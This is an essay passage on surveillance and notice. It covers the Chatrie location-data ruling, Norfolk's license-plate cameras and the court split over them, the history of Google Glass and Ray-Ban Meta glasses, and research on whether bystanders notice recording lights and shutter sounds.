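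The theory's central idea, that a collection can be private even if its parts are not, survived in Kagan's opinion. Ginsburg had applied it to the data that agents gathered about Jones, while Kagan applied it to the database from which the police took their two hours of records. She wrote that the danger comes from the government being able to get at all of a person's movements and then choose among them. Google's database had few gaps, so she never had to decide how complete a record must be before this reasoning applies. A judge considering a patchier database still has to ask how much it reveals as a whole, which is essentially the mosaic question.

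Kagan's opinion also partly resembles Kerr's rival approach, equilibrium adjustment. She quoted an earlier statement that the Court tries to preserve the degree of privacy that existed when the Amendment was adopted, and she set one rule for all uses of the technology, however brief. Kerr himself had supported the government, arguing in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) that obtaining the records was likely not a search of Chatrie's papers. After the ruling, in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he called the opinion surprising and said that people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home.

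Other scholars have focused on how far the ruling reaches. Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, calls it the most important Fourth Amendment case of the century and thinks it dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine. But he answers only "maybe" on whether the government can still buy personal data from brokers, which could give police much the same information without a warrant. John Wrench argues, in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court’s New Katz* (2026), that the Court now applies the privacy test in light of founding-era principles, and that older decisions extend to new situations only where their reasoning is compatible. If he is right, *Knotts* alone cannot settle what police may do with cameras beside a public road. Wrench has an interest in the answer, since he works for the Institute for Justice, a law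 firm suing Norfolk, Virginia, over such cameras.

### Cameras on poles in Norfolk

A *license plate reader* photographs passing cars, reads their plates and stores each sighting with its time and place in a searchable database. The dominant American supplier, Flock Safety, has cameras in more than 5,000 cities and towns, according to an advocacy group's count cited in Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground Over Flock Safety’s License Plate Camera*. The cameras typically sit on poles in plain sight, but they are a much poorer cue than a police officer on the corner writing down plate numbers would be. A driver passes one in a second or two while watching the traffic. If she notices it, she may take it for part of the traffic lights, and she can't see that it stores her plate or who will be able to look it up.

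*Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, describes one such system. Norfolk's police operate 176 cameras in 75 clusters across 66 square miles, and they receive data from 43 more cameras that belong to others. When choosing sites, the police considered how easily a criminal could avoid the cameras. Two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued to stop the system. In four and a half months of early 2025, it photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. The plaintiffs thought these counts were too low because they included only complete plate readings, and the city thought they were too high because some pictures came from the same camera seconds apart.

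Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city in January 2026, five months before the *Chatrie* decision. He held that Schmidt and Arrington could challenge the taking and storing of the pictures but not police searches of the database, because no officer had looked them up outside the lawsuit. That holding makes it hard to challenge surveillance that gives no cue. A driver ordinarily can't learn that an officer has searched for her plate unless prosecutors use the result against her, and the judge in her criminal case may admit the evidence anyway.

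Davis nevertheless considered what the database could reveal if officers did search it, and concluded that it could not show all of anyone's movements. Schmidt and Arrington were among the 5 percent of drivers whom the cameras caught most often, but on days when the cameras caught them several times, the sightings were on average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. The system generally couldn't show where a trip had begun or ended. Davis compared it to Baltimore's aerial pictures with each one covered by a black sheet that had 75 holes punched in it. He accepted that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but concluded that Norfolk's had not yet done so.

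He also gave some weight to a 2025 Virginia law that generally limits storage to 21 days, restricts sharing to agencies within the state and allows searches only for listed purposes. The plaintiffs appealed. WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) reported in July that the case was before the Fourth Circuit, which can draw on Kagan's opinion. That court ruled against Baltimore's surveillance planes by one vote and split evenly over Chatrie, so its judges may well divide again.

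### Three, a hundred and seven hundred readings a day

Davis relied heavily on how rarely the cameras recorded anyone. He noted that Carpenter's phone had produced 30 to 50 times as many location readings a day as the cameras had for the plaintiffs' cars.

| System | Readings a day | Precision of each reading | Places covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk's plate cameras, early 2025 | About 3.5 for Schmidt, 2.4 for Arrington | The spot in front of the camera | 75 places on public roads |
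| Carpenter's cell-site records | 101 | One-eighth of a square mile to four square miles | Wherever the phone connected |
| Google's Location History | 720 | About 20 meters | Wherever the phone went, including indoors |

These figures show that Norfolk's cameras did not track anyone in 2025 as closely as phone records do, but they are a weak measure of what the police could learn. At one reading every two minutes, Google gave the police no more than about 60 readings for each of the nine people in the second step. Norfolk's database kept sightings for three weeks, so by raw count it held about 73 of Schmidt's car and 50 of Arrington's at any given time. If judges counted only the readings police could obtain, the two cases would look much alike. But the police could learn more about a single afternoon from Google's readings, and more about habits, such as driving past the same corner every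 Sunday morning, from the cameras.

The comparison also covers only one city's network, at its size in early 2025. A search that includes other cities' cameras can follow a car across the country, and cities can keep adding cameras.

### Judges after the *Chatrie* ruling

The first decision on plate readers after June 2026 came in September from a federal court in California, according to Kerr's post on Reason. In *United States v. Riley*, which is unrelated to the case about Michael Riley's greenhouse, police investigating two kidnappings searched the cameras of Culver City and Carson and obtained four photographs of the defendant's whereabouts from each. The court found no search, because the police could not have recreated the complete paths he drove and had not learned about his personal life. The reason about his personal life fits badly with Kagan's opinion, since she had refused to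 judge surveillance by what it turned up. The reason about his paths is sounder if the court meant that the two cities' cameras could never have shown much more.

In October, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, ruled the other way (Constantin, 2026, *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*). A deputy had looked up a car on the highway, apparently only because it had a California plate, and got back a month of its locations, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill threw out the evidence and called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance" (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). She also warned that as the cameras multiplied, they could become like a fleet of drones that never lost sight of a vehicle.

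Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, less than either plaintiff's average in Norfolk, so the number of sightings can't explain the different outcomes. The Oklahoma search covered several states, and the deputy had no suspicion at all. His motive bears on whether a search was reasonable, not on whether one occurred, but it shows how casually an officer can use the archive when he doesn't have to justify himself to a judge.

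Judge Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected Hill's reasoning in November in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis described each sighting as a snapshot of a car on a public road, taken only when the driver passes a camera. He declined to speculate about what Flock's system might become. Such caution is normal for a trial judge, but it means that each court considers the network at its current size. By the time there are enough cameras to trouble a judge, people may be used to them, a problem homeowners also face with drones.

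Both judges could draw on Kagan's reasons for setting Knotts's case aside. Her remarks about beepers favor Hill, since a database that police can search retrospectively, with almost no effort, is not rudimentary. Her remarks about public roads favor Lewis, but they cannot be decisive on their own, because Jones's Jeep also traveled on public roads, and Kagan counted the five justices who thought that tracking it had invaded his privacy. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* has a similar weakness. It relies on Knotts's case and attributes the outcome of Jones's case to the physical installation of the tracker. The Court did decide Jones's case on that ground, but *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both built on the five justices' privacy reasoning.

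The Eleventh Circuit, an appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial judges in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, may rule first. It heard arguments about plate readers on July 29 in the case of Robert Slaybaugh and had not ruled when Kerr wrote on September 16. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) argues that recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. But federal courts have been more divided than his title suggests. Davis found that nearly every court before 2026 had sided with the police, and the judges in *Riley* and in Alabama did too.

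Kerr thinks courts have only two coherent choices, according to Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*. They can hold that using the cameras is always a search, or that it is never a search on public roads. If the rule depended on the number of cameras in a town, police could stay just below the limit. If it depended on combining pictures from different cameras, officers would find it hard to apply.

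Courts might avoid both problems with a third rule, which would require a warrant to search stored sightings but let police check passing plates against a list of wanted cars. This would reflect Kagan's concern about looking into the past, and nobody would have to count cameras. But police would, awkwardly, need a warrant to see yesterday's pictures from a single plate reader, even though Roberts was careful in *Carpenter* not to question ordinary security cameras, and one at the shop next door may have filmed the same car.

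### Searching without a plate number

Plate readers existed for years before Flock, but AI has made them useful to an officer who doesn't know the plate. Norfolk's software reads the number and records the car's make, type, color and distinctive features such as roof racks and bumper stickers, which Flock calls a "Vehicle Fingerprint". An officer can search by partial plate, description or both, or call up every picture that one camera took during a given period. The latter search resembles the first step of the geofence warrant in Chatrie's case, except that the pictures identify cars and no judge has to approve the request.

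Baltimore's analysts had to follow dots by hand, whereas Flock's software finds the same car in different pictures. It also alerts officers when a car on a "hotlist" passes a camera.

Linked camera networks remove another limit, the need to have officers or equipment where the suspect goes. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who, it said, had given herself an abortion. The search included states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his office wanted to get her to a hospital, as Sanders recounts from a report by the news site 404 Media. A county sheriff could never have sent deputies to 83,000 places. Virginia's ban on sharing plate data outside the state restores part of that limit.

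### What the cameras do about crime

Tokson acknowledges that defenders of plate readers point to studies suggesting the cameras can reduce car thefts and help solve other crimes. For the second claim, he links to a list of seven solved cases on Police1, a website for police officers. The list cannot show how many of those cases detectives would have solved anyway. Norfolk's police have used the cameras to find stolen cars, missing people and vehicles that had left the scenes of violent crimes.

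One would most expect the cameras to affect car theft, because the police already know the plate they want. But the software could check passing plates against a hotlist and immediately delete the rest. An effect on theft is therefore better evidence for using the cameras than for keeping three weeks of everyone's sightings. The archive is most useful for crimes like the kidnappings in California, where police learn only afterwards which car to look for.

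The inconspicuousness of plate reader searches is also most useful to officers who abuse them. Tokson mentions numerous reports of policemen using plate readers to stalk women. A woman and her neighbors might notice an officer who parked outside her house every evening, but not one who typed her plate into a database. Virginia's audit procedure may catch some of these officers, but only if someone checks the logs for this kind of abuse.

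### Maps, garbage bags and canceled contracts

The Institute for Justice (2025) complains that the cameras create an atmosphere in which everyone knows that police are tracking them on the road. If so, people know it mainly from news reports and lawsuits, since so many drivers don't notice the cameras. As after Snowden's revelations, people who know about the tracking still can't tell when or where someone is watching them.

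Activists have tried to show people where the cameras are. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A can of spray paint is not an argument* describes DeFlock, a crowdsourced map of plate readers, and FlockHopper, a tool that plans routes around them. Stickers in San Francisco warn people of a nearby camera. Carl Gunn, of St. Petersburg, Florida, taped a sign to his pool skimmer and sat in a lawn chair for hours, holding the sign in front of a camera lens. Other opponents have vandalized cameras.

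The maps replace a cue fairly well for people who consult them, and they are available before a trip, when a driver can still change her route. But most drivers won't check a map before buying groceries, and the cameras are harder to avoid where police have placed them to prevent avoidance. The maps also don't show whether an officer has looked up a driver's car.

Political pressure has had more effect on some networks. Tokson reports that more than 80 cities have canceled plate reader contracts or declined to renew them. Residents could demand this because, as in Baltimore in 2020, they had found out about the system. But the number is small compared with Flock's 5,000 cities and towns, and leaving can be difficult. When Elgin Community College in Illinois tried to cancel its contract, Flock refused, according to Reason. The college tied garbage bags over the cameras, and Flock's technicians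 cut the bags off.

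## Google Glass and Ray-Ban Meta: a conspicuous camera and an inconspicuous one

Police and their contractors operated the planes, trackers and plate cameras, but Google Glass put a camera on the faces of private citizens, whom the Fourth Amendment does not restrict. It was a thin metal band worn like glasses, with a thick right arm that held a camera and a tiny screen just above the eye. The person using such a device is its *wearer*, and anyone else its sensors pick up is a *bystander*. The wearer of Google Glass could read messages and directions on the screen and take photographs or video by pressing a button or speaking a command.

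Google began delivering Glass to selected buyers in 2013, at $1,500 a pair. In May 2014 it offered a limited supply to the public, according to *Google Glass Doesn't Have a Privacy Problem. You Do* (Boesel, 2014), an opinion piece in Time. By then many people disliked it. The 5 Point, a bar in Seattle, had announced a ban in March 2013, before any customer had a pair. Other bars, movie theaters and casinos followed because Glass could record, according to Social Media Today. Restaurants turned wearers away, and people online called them "glassholes", according to *Meta's Ray-Bans are being banned from pubs, restaurants, and theatres* (Cluley, 2026). In February 2014 a technology writer said someone had assaulted her for wearing Glass at Molotov's, a punk bar in San Francisco.

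That month Google published a list of dos and don'ts for its early users. The company told them not to be "creepy or rude (aka, a 'Glasshole')", to ask permission before filming anyone, and to follow the rules that applied to phone cameras, since it considered the camera on Glass no different.

### Thirty-one people in Seattle cafés

*In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) describes an in-person study of reactions to these glasses, which overlay digital images on what the wearer sees. The researchers attached a non-working camera to a pair of video glasses and took turns wearing them in eight Seattle cafés during the spring and summer of 2013. One sat working in the glasses while the other watched the room. After 20 to 90 minutes, the second researcher interviewed customers who had reacted to the glasses or had probably seen them. They held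 12 of these sessions and interviewed 31 people.

Eleven of the 31 had not particularly noticed the glasses. The share who did not notice was probably higher among all customers, because the researchers sought out people likely to have noticed and left alone anyone absorbed in a laptop or a conversation. An odd-looking device is therefore a much better cue than a hidden one, but many people in the same room still fail to notice it.

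Once they knew about the camera, 16 of the 31 people were indifferent to it, 12 reacted negatively and one reacted positively. Some had mixed feelings. Ten thought that recording with the glasses was similar to recording with a phone, as Google claimed, and eight thought it was different. Those who were indifferent often reasoned that street cameras and phones already filmed them everywhere. But more than half of the 31 said that the glasses made recording harder to notice. A dance student asked, "Does it blink?" She said that filming with a phone is obvious, but that with the glasses she would wonder whether the wearer was recording her conversation.

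Seventeen interviewees wanted the wearer to ask before recording them, though some doubted that this was practical. One retired marine biologist said he would mind only if the wearer looked "like a pervert". A teacher mimed a man going around photographing "hot girls". Denning and colleagues treat their counts as rough because the study was mainly exploratory, and they expect attitudes to vary by city and country. The interviews are more useful for showing how people decided whether to object. They judged the wearer by his appearance, as they would a man with a camera in a park.

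### Whether privacy sank Glass

Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in 2015. Social Media Today attributes this to limited hardware, a lack of useful functions, the price and the stigma of wearing it in public. In a 2014 survey by the research firm Toluna, 72 percent of Americans gave privacy as a reason for not wanting Glass. That probably overstates how much privacy mattered, because most of them would not have spent $1,500 on it anyway, and giving a principled reason was easy.

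Google kept selling Glass to companies until 2023, mainly for workers who needed to see instructions while both hands were busy. In a factory, the device had a clear use, the employer paid for it, and colleagues knew why someone was wearing it. These conditions removed all of the main obstacles at once, so the workplace version's longer life cannot show which one mattered most to consumers.

Boesel thought critics were blaming the wrong thing. She used "foregrounding" for cases in which a new technology makes an existing problem more visible and people mistake the technology for the cause. Men took suggestive photographs of women without consent before Glass existed, she argued, and banning it would not stop them. She was right that the device doesn't change what such men want, but a woman who can see the camera has some chance to turn away or complain, so its design still matters to her.

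### A camera in ordinary frames

In 2023 Meta and EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban, introduced the Ray-Ban Meta glasses to replace a 2021 model. Tom's Guide's *Smart glasses vs. regular glasses* describes them as slightly chunky Ray-Ban Wayfarers that people easily miss unless they know what to look for. heise online's *Students identify passers-by with Metas smart glasses* points out that Glass's exotic design made it far more recognizable. In an interview quoted by TechRadar's *We stop thinking about the data that we're giving away*, Meta's head of fashion, Eva Chen, said that its latest frames were built "to blend into and be a part of your personal style".

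The wearer takes a photo or video by pressing a button on the arm or saying "Hey Meta" and a command, according to Fortune (2026), and a small light on the front shows when the camera is in use. The glasses also play music, make calls and stream live video to Facebook and Instagram. An AI assistant can translate speech. It can also describe what is in front of the camera, which is especially useful to blind people. Meta is also working on a version that would capture the wearer's surroundings all day, as Janusz Swierczynski of Oxford's business school writes in *Meta glasses' privacy protections neglect those being watched*.

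Sales have grown quickly. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025) reported 2 million pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses sold since launch. Its *Q4/Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reported more than 7 million AI glasses sold across all its brands in 2025 alone. In June 2026 Meta added a line without the Ray-Ban name, according to *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026). It starts at $299, comes in 26 styles and includes a frame designed with Kylie Jenner.

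The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped 4.2 million AI glasses in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and that Meta accounted for 3.4 million of them (cited in EconoTimes, *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds*, 2026). Cheaper rivals are appearing too. In August 2026 Kmart quickly sold out of A$89 camera glasses in Australia, according to *Smart glasses are going mainstream* (Weatherall and Stilinovic, 2026). Google plans to launch its own AI glasses by the end of 2026.

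Meta's success suggests that a camera on the face does not by itself put buyers off. It is weaker evidence about why Glass failed, because Meta changed the price, the functions and the looks all at once. Ordinary frames also spare the wearer ridicule and remove a cue that would alert bystanders to the camera, and nobody can separate these two effects.

### How often people notice

Researchers do not seem to have measured how often people recognize Ray-Ban Meta glasses in public, so the best evidence so far comes from wearers. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025) analyzed 112 YouTube videos about such devices. Wearers of the Ray-Ban model reported that the recording light was hard to see by day and that many bystanders did not know what it meant. One said that his fiancée disliked his taking pictures with a phone but "doesn't even notice" when he uses the glasses. People who make videos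 about their gadgets are not typical wearers, but strangers are unlikely to notice the camera more readily than his fiancée did.

An experiment at Cornell University shows how bystanders behave when they know someone is wearing smart glasses. Neuroscience News' *Smart Glasses, Dumb Etiquette?* describes the 2023 study, in which five pairs of people discussed how to survive in a desert. One member of each pair wore Spectacles, augmented reality glasses made by Snap, with filters that turned the other person into a deer, a cat, a bear, a clown or a "pig-bunny". The filters relaxed the wearers. Their partners felt disempowered, because they did not know what the wearer saw or whether the glasses were recording, and the dark lenses hid the wearer's eyes. A few partners demanded to know what the wearer was seeing or moved their faces to evade the filters.

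Five pairs are too few to show how common these reactions are, and the filters were stranger than anything most wearers use. But the partners could resist only because they knew about the glasses. A bystander on the street who mistakes the glasses for sunglasses has no reason to ask anything.

### What some wearers film

Researchers at the University of Sydney collected 350 Instagram videos, posted between September 2023 and March 2026, to study men who call themselves pickup artists and film their approaches to women. *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (University of Sydney, 2026) reports that men filmed women at work, at the gym and in swimwear on the beach. The researchers classified about 60 percent of the encounters in covert videos shot from the man's point of view as potential harassment. In about 43 percent of the videos they analyzed, women also faced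 abusive comments online, and some commenters revealed personal details.

These percentages describe pickup-artist videos rather than smart-glasses use in general, because the researchers searched for hashtags that pickup artists use. They kept videos that looked staged because they often could not tell whether a video was real. They also found that harassment was more severe where the filming seemed more covert, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women*. A hidden camera may embolden a man to harass, but men who already intend to harass may also prefer hidden cameras, and we cannot tell from the videos which came first.

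The harm can last much longer than the encounter. 404 Media cites a BBC report about a woman whose video appeared online with her phone number. She said strangers bombarded her with calls for weeks, and that men came to her workplace, repeated lines from the video and demanded her social media details. Abigail Roberson also suffered when people recognized her on flour posters, but the posters did not include her address.

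Fareed Kaviani of Monash University led a survey of more than 1,000 Australian adults in which 17 percent of smart-glasses owners said they had recorded people without consent or filmed in prohibited places, Information Age reported. The researchers had advertised the survey on Facebook and warned in Stuff (2024) that it may have attracted enthusiasts. The sample probably doesn't represent owners today. Some owners may also not have admitted what they had done.

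In July 2026 Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, promised to remove videos that harass people in this way. Instagram has since disabled several accounts with millions of followers, according to *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026). Almost a month after the promise, 404 Media's reporter still easily found pages of such videos. Even when Instagram removes a video, the woman has already lost her chance to refuse.

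### Signs at the door

Private venues began making their own rules, as they had with Glass. In August 2026 the London restaurateur Jeremy King said he would not let customers wear smart glasses, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Thought They Were Regular Glasses"*. Monopoly Events, which runs fan conventions in Britain, banned them after guests and talent agencies complained about covert filming. The hacker conference DEF CON banned camera glasses even for people who need them to see, and told attendees to bring another pair. Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) reports that some schools have also banned them, as have courts in Philadelphia and elsewhere.

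The best-known report of a smart-glasses ban was wrong. Tim Martin, who runs the British pub chain Wetherspoon, said that his pubs' general code forbade filming people without permission and that "our instinct is to say turn off the cameras". PetaPixel's *UK Venues Ban Meta Smart Glasses En Masse* (2026) and other outlets reported this as an outright ban at more than 800 pubs. The chain then told UC Today, in *UK Pub Chain Clarifies Smart Glasses 'Ban' Reports* (2026), that it had no policy on smart glasses and applied the same rules to them as to phones. Google had also taken the position in 2014 that the rules for phones should apply to Glass.

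A rule against covert filming is fairer than a ban on the glasses because it leaves a blind customer free to use the AI assistant. But a bartender can enforce that rule only if he can tell when someone is filming. A ban is easier to enforce because he only has to recognize the frames, though even that is harder than it was with Glass, which a doorman could spot from across the room.

### The two devices side by side

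| Feature | Google Glass | Ray-Ban Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Metal band with a screen above one eye | Slightly thick sunglasses or spectacles |
| Price | $1,500 | A few hundred dollars |
| Starting the camera | Button or voice | Button or voice |
| Other uses | Messages, directions | Music, calls, live video, AI assistant |
| What tells a bystander it is a camera | The shape of the whole device | A small lens, and a light during capture |
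| Insult | "Glasshole" | "Pervert glasses" |
| Result | Google ended consumer sales in 2015 | More than 7 million AI glasses sold in 2025, counting sister brands |

The cameras on the two devices work in much the same way. The main difference is what a bystander can see when the camera is off. Glass always drew attention, so its wearer faced suspicion even when only checking a map, while a wearer of the Ray-Ban model usually faces none, even when filming.

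Critics used "glasshole" to mock the wearer's manners, and perhaps his money, in a city where many people resented technology workers, whereas "pervert glasses" is an accusation of specific behavior, which the Seattle teacher had acted out in 2013.

### Whether shame can reach a hidden camera

Social disapproval has limited staring because the person being stared at, or someone nearby, can notice and respond. With Ray-Ban Meta, a bystander has to notice the glasses and then challenge the wearer. Swierczynski observes that asking someone to stop can feel like a "social faux pas", and a columnist in The Irish Times adds that it may not be safe. Courteous wearers would make up for some of this, but Wang and Yi surveyed 525 people in China for *Mind the Gap* (2026) and found that bystanders consistently want more information and protection than wearers are willing to give.

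The backlash of 2026 affected wearers mostly through public criticism. Activists put up spoof advertisements at London bus stops, the singer Lorde told a festival crowd to skip the glasses, and social media users suggested punching people who wore them. Engadget's *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* interviewed five owners and would-be buyers. One had stopped using her pair, which she called "a fancy paper weight". Another had never worn his outside his home, for fear of looking like a creep. A third folded his glasses and hung them on his shirt in crowds to show he was not using them. A fourth was having second thoughts about buying a pair, and the fifth had not changed his habits.

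None of the five had received an unwelcome comment in person. They had read what people said online and imagined strangers thinking it. Shame can therefore restrain wearers even when nobody recognizes the glasses, as long as they care what bystanders would think if they knew. Five people are hardly a representative sample, and these were the sort of wearers with the least to be ashamed of. The pickup artists, by contrast, gain followers from the conduct that the insult condemns.

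The public also learned about these men mainly because they posted their videos. When a man films women and keeps the recordings to himself or shares them in a private group, the public sees nothing to condemn. With Glass, people could object to the device before anyone had misused it.

Sales figures do not yet show whether the backlash has deterred many people from buying Meta's glasses. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from AI glasses almost doubled in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026). In the third quarter its revenue from wearables, which also include glasses with built-in hearing aids, rose by 20 percent. Sales of the Ray-Ban model slowed, according to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters report, which does not give a cause. The mockery peaked in the summer, so the backlash could explain the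 slowdown. But customers may also be waiting for Google's glasses, and growth usually slows after a year as strong as 2025.

Bystanders have meanwhile looked for substitutes for the missing cue. Nearby Glasses, a free app by Yves Jeanrenaud, alerts people when smart glasses may be close, but it cannot identify the wearer or detect whether the glasses are filming. Hong reports more than 100,000 downloads. Jeanrenaud calls the app an "imperfect approach".

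Familiarity may help more. One person interviewed in Seattle expected that if such glasses became popular, "people would be clued in", and the columnist in The Irish Times hopes that Meta's are becoming recognizable enough to serve as a warning. Many people have probably learned from the publicity of 2026 what the Ray-Ban frames look like. But anyone who suspects those frames will also suspect people wearing plain Wayfarers, and will have more designs to learn as Meta's 26 new styles, Kmart's glasses and Google's come into use.

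## Recording lights and shutter sounds as substitutes for visible equipment

When a camera looks like an ordinary pair of glasses, its maker can add a signal to replace the cue that the shape no longer gives. A *recording indicator* is a light, sound or other signal built into a device to tell others that it is capturing them. The man in the park who raised his camera needed no indicator, because anyone could see what he was doing and which way the lens pointed. A dot of light or a short sound replaces that cue only if all of the following happen, in this order:

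1. The indicator is present and working whenever the device captures something.
2. The bystander perceives it.
3. She understands that it means recording.
4. She believes it, both when it is on and when it is off.
5. She still has time and some means to act, for instance by turning away, leaving or objecting.

If half of the people around a wearer face him, half of those see the recording light, and half of those who see it know what it means, then one bystander in eight knows about the recording. The rates are made up, but the example illustrates why improving a single step often helps less than expected. A light bright enough for everyone facing the wearer to see would raise the share only to one in four, because half the bystanders would still have their backs to him and half of the rest would not know what the light meant.

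### The light on Ray-Ban Meta glasses

Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a white indicator light on the front of the frame. It flashes briefly when the wearer takes a photograph and keeps blinking while he records video for the glasses' gallery, according to Biometric Update, and he cannot switch it off. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2026) gives its size as 2 millimeters, up from 0.9 on the previous model. The new light is still small, but if both figures are diameters, it has nearly five times the area of the old one.

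A bystander who sees the light can infer little more than that the camera is in use. She can't tell whether she is in the picture, or whether the video is going to the wearer's phone or streaming live on Instagram. Meta describes the light as a signal for photos and video, so an unlit light doesn't show that the microphones are off. She also has no time to react to a photograph, because it has already been taken by the time she sees the flash.

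Meta has worked hardest on keeping the light functioning. The second generation of the glasses disables the camera if someone covers the light. *From Glassholes to 'pervert glasses'*, a blog post by the ad-blocker company AdGuard, reports that people have tampered with the light anyway and that sellers have offered stickers and modification services. In July 2026, Meta responded with a compulsory update that shuts off the camera when the glasses detect a damaged or destroyed light. It also promised to remove advertisements for modification services and said it might sue the people offering them. *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026) reports that on August 27 Meta extended the check, which had run only at the start of a recording, to the whole recording.

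These changes make it harder for a wearer to record with no light at all, which matters most when he intends to harass someone. They don't help a bystander who doesn't notice or recognize the light, as AdGuard points out. In the example above, seven in eight bystanders were still uninformed even though every light was assumed to work.

An unlit recording light may also stop being a reliable sign that a camera is off. In July 2026, Tom's Guide's *I praised Meta’s smart glasses privacy update yesterday* described reports that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses that record audio continuously and take a photograph every few seconds. Executives reportedly planned to keep the light off in that mode because of "LED fatigue", a reasonable worry since people soon stop noticing a light that shines all day. But if Meta sold such glasses, bystanders who couldn't tell the models apart would have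 to doubt an unlit light on the older ones too.

### How many people notice a light

The most careful measurements of whether people notice recording lights come from studies of laptops. For *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues brought 98 people into a laboratory and told them the study was about how people perform computer tasks. Each participant read, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a talk on a laptop, then filled in a paper test on the desk in front of it. At a random moment in each task, the webcam recorded for ten seconds and a blue light came on beside the lens.

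Afterwards, 28 percent of participants mentioned the light or the webcam unprompted when asked about the computer task, and none did for the paper test. When shown a list of things that might have happened, 45 percent picked the light for the computer task and 5 percent for the paper test. People may pick things they did not really see, but the webcam footage supports the 45 percent figure, since it shows 49 percent looking at the camera during the computer task.

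Many participants who noticed the light did not seem to understand it. Of the 44 who picked the light for the computer task, 20 did not also pick the statement that the webcam had begun recording, though some may have overlooked that they could choose more than one answer. If their answers are accurate, only 24 of the 98 participants saw the light and knew what it meant, although it was directly in front of them and within arm's reach.

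In a second experiment, the researchers tested a much larger signal with 81 new participants. For 44 of them, a translucent red camera symbol blinked across the whole screen and then moved to a corner. The comparison group had only the light. During the computer task, 93 percent of the first group noticed the symbol, while 41 percent of the comparison group noticed the light. During the paper test, the figures were 59 and 5 percent. But the symbol did not help more people understand that the webcam was recording. Only 25 percent of those who had the symbol reported that the webcam was recording during the computer task, against 38 percent of those who had the light, a difference small enough to be chance. Some remembered only red arrows or flashing shapes.

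A recording light on a pair of glasses should be easier to notice than a webcam light on a laptop, because people look at faces more readily than at the edge of a screen. But the wearer may be across the street, in sunshine, or gone in three seconds. Civil inattention also makes the light easier to miss. The polite glances in the Finnish street experiment were short enough to fall between two blinks of a light, so a bystander would have to stare to be sure. Portnoff and colleagues tested a blinking webcam light in a pilot and saw no significant improvement, although their hardware allowed only one blink every two seconds.

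The evidence on recording lights in smart glasses comes mostly from wearers' accounts and survey responses. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a two-week diary study in which 15 wearers reported that glare, distance, crowds and unfamiliarity could all hide the light or its meaning from others, and that they had to explain it. The YouTube reviewers also found the light hard to see by day, but neither group could know how many strangers had missed it.

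In Wang and Yi's survey in China of 293 bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers, only 41 percent of the bystanders and 35 percent of the wearers thought recording lights were sufficient. Between 30 and 44 percent of each group shared each of four complaints: the lights are too small, are hard to see in bright surroundings, mean nothing to people who don't know them, and are easy to block. The respondents had just seen photographs showing where the light is, so they were better informed than people on the street, and more than 80 percent had a university degree. The survey measured opinions about the lights, not how many people noticed one. Still, wearers have an interest in finding the light sufficient, and they were no more satisfied with it than bystanders.

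Lights work worst for people who are busy or cannot see well. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which eight people familiar with the technology designed five alternative indicators. Seven students then imagined themselves as bystanders in eight situations, including taking an exam, filling in a bank form and playing volleyball, and rated how useful each design would be. They rated the two designs that relied on sight alone poorly, even though both used a large screen across the front of the headset. In six of the eight situations, their favorite was a notification on the bystander's phone whenever a wearer who was recording looked at her. The students disliked a design with a flashing light and a tone that grew louder, but its average ranking rose from 2.7 to 3.9 when they imagined being distracted.

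The study can't establish much because only seven people took part, and they rated written descriptions. The researchers had calculated that they needed 28 participants, and they ran no significance tests. The participants' favorite design also requires glasses with eye tracking and a phone that accepts messages from strangers' devices. One of the experienced wearers Wang and Yi interviewed expected phone makers to block such messages.

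### Shutter sounds in Japan and South Korea

A shutter sound, unlike a recording light, reaches people who have their backs to the camera. Phones in Japan and South Korea kept the sound long after owners elsewhere could turn it off. Soon after camera phones went on sale in Japan around 2000, carriers and manufacturers there agreed to use a shutter sound that owners cannot silence, though no statute required it. Their main aim was to deter men from secretly photographing women on trains and escalators. In 2004 the Telecommunications Technology Association, a South Korean standards body, adopted a similar rule that phones make a sound of 60 to 68 decibels, roughly the volume of a conversation, even when set to silent.

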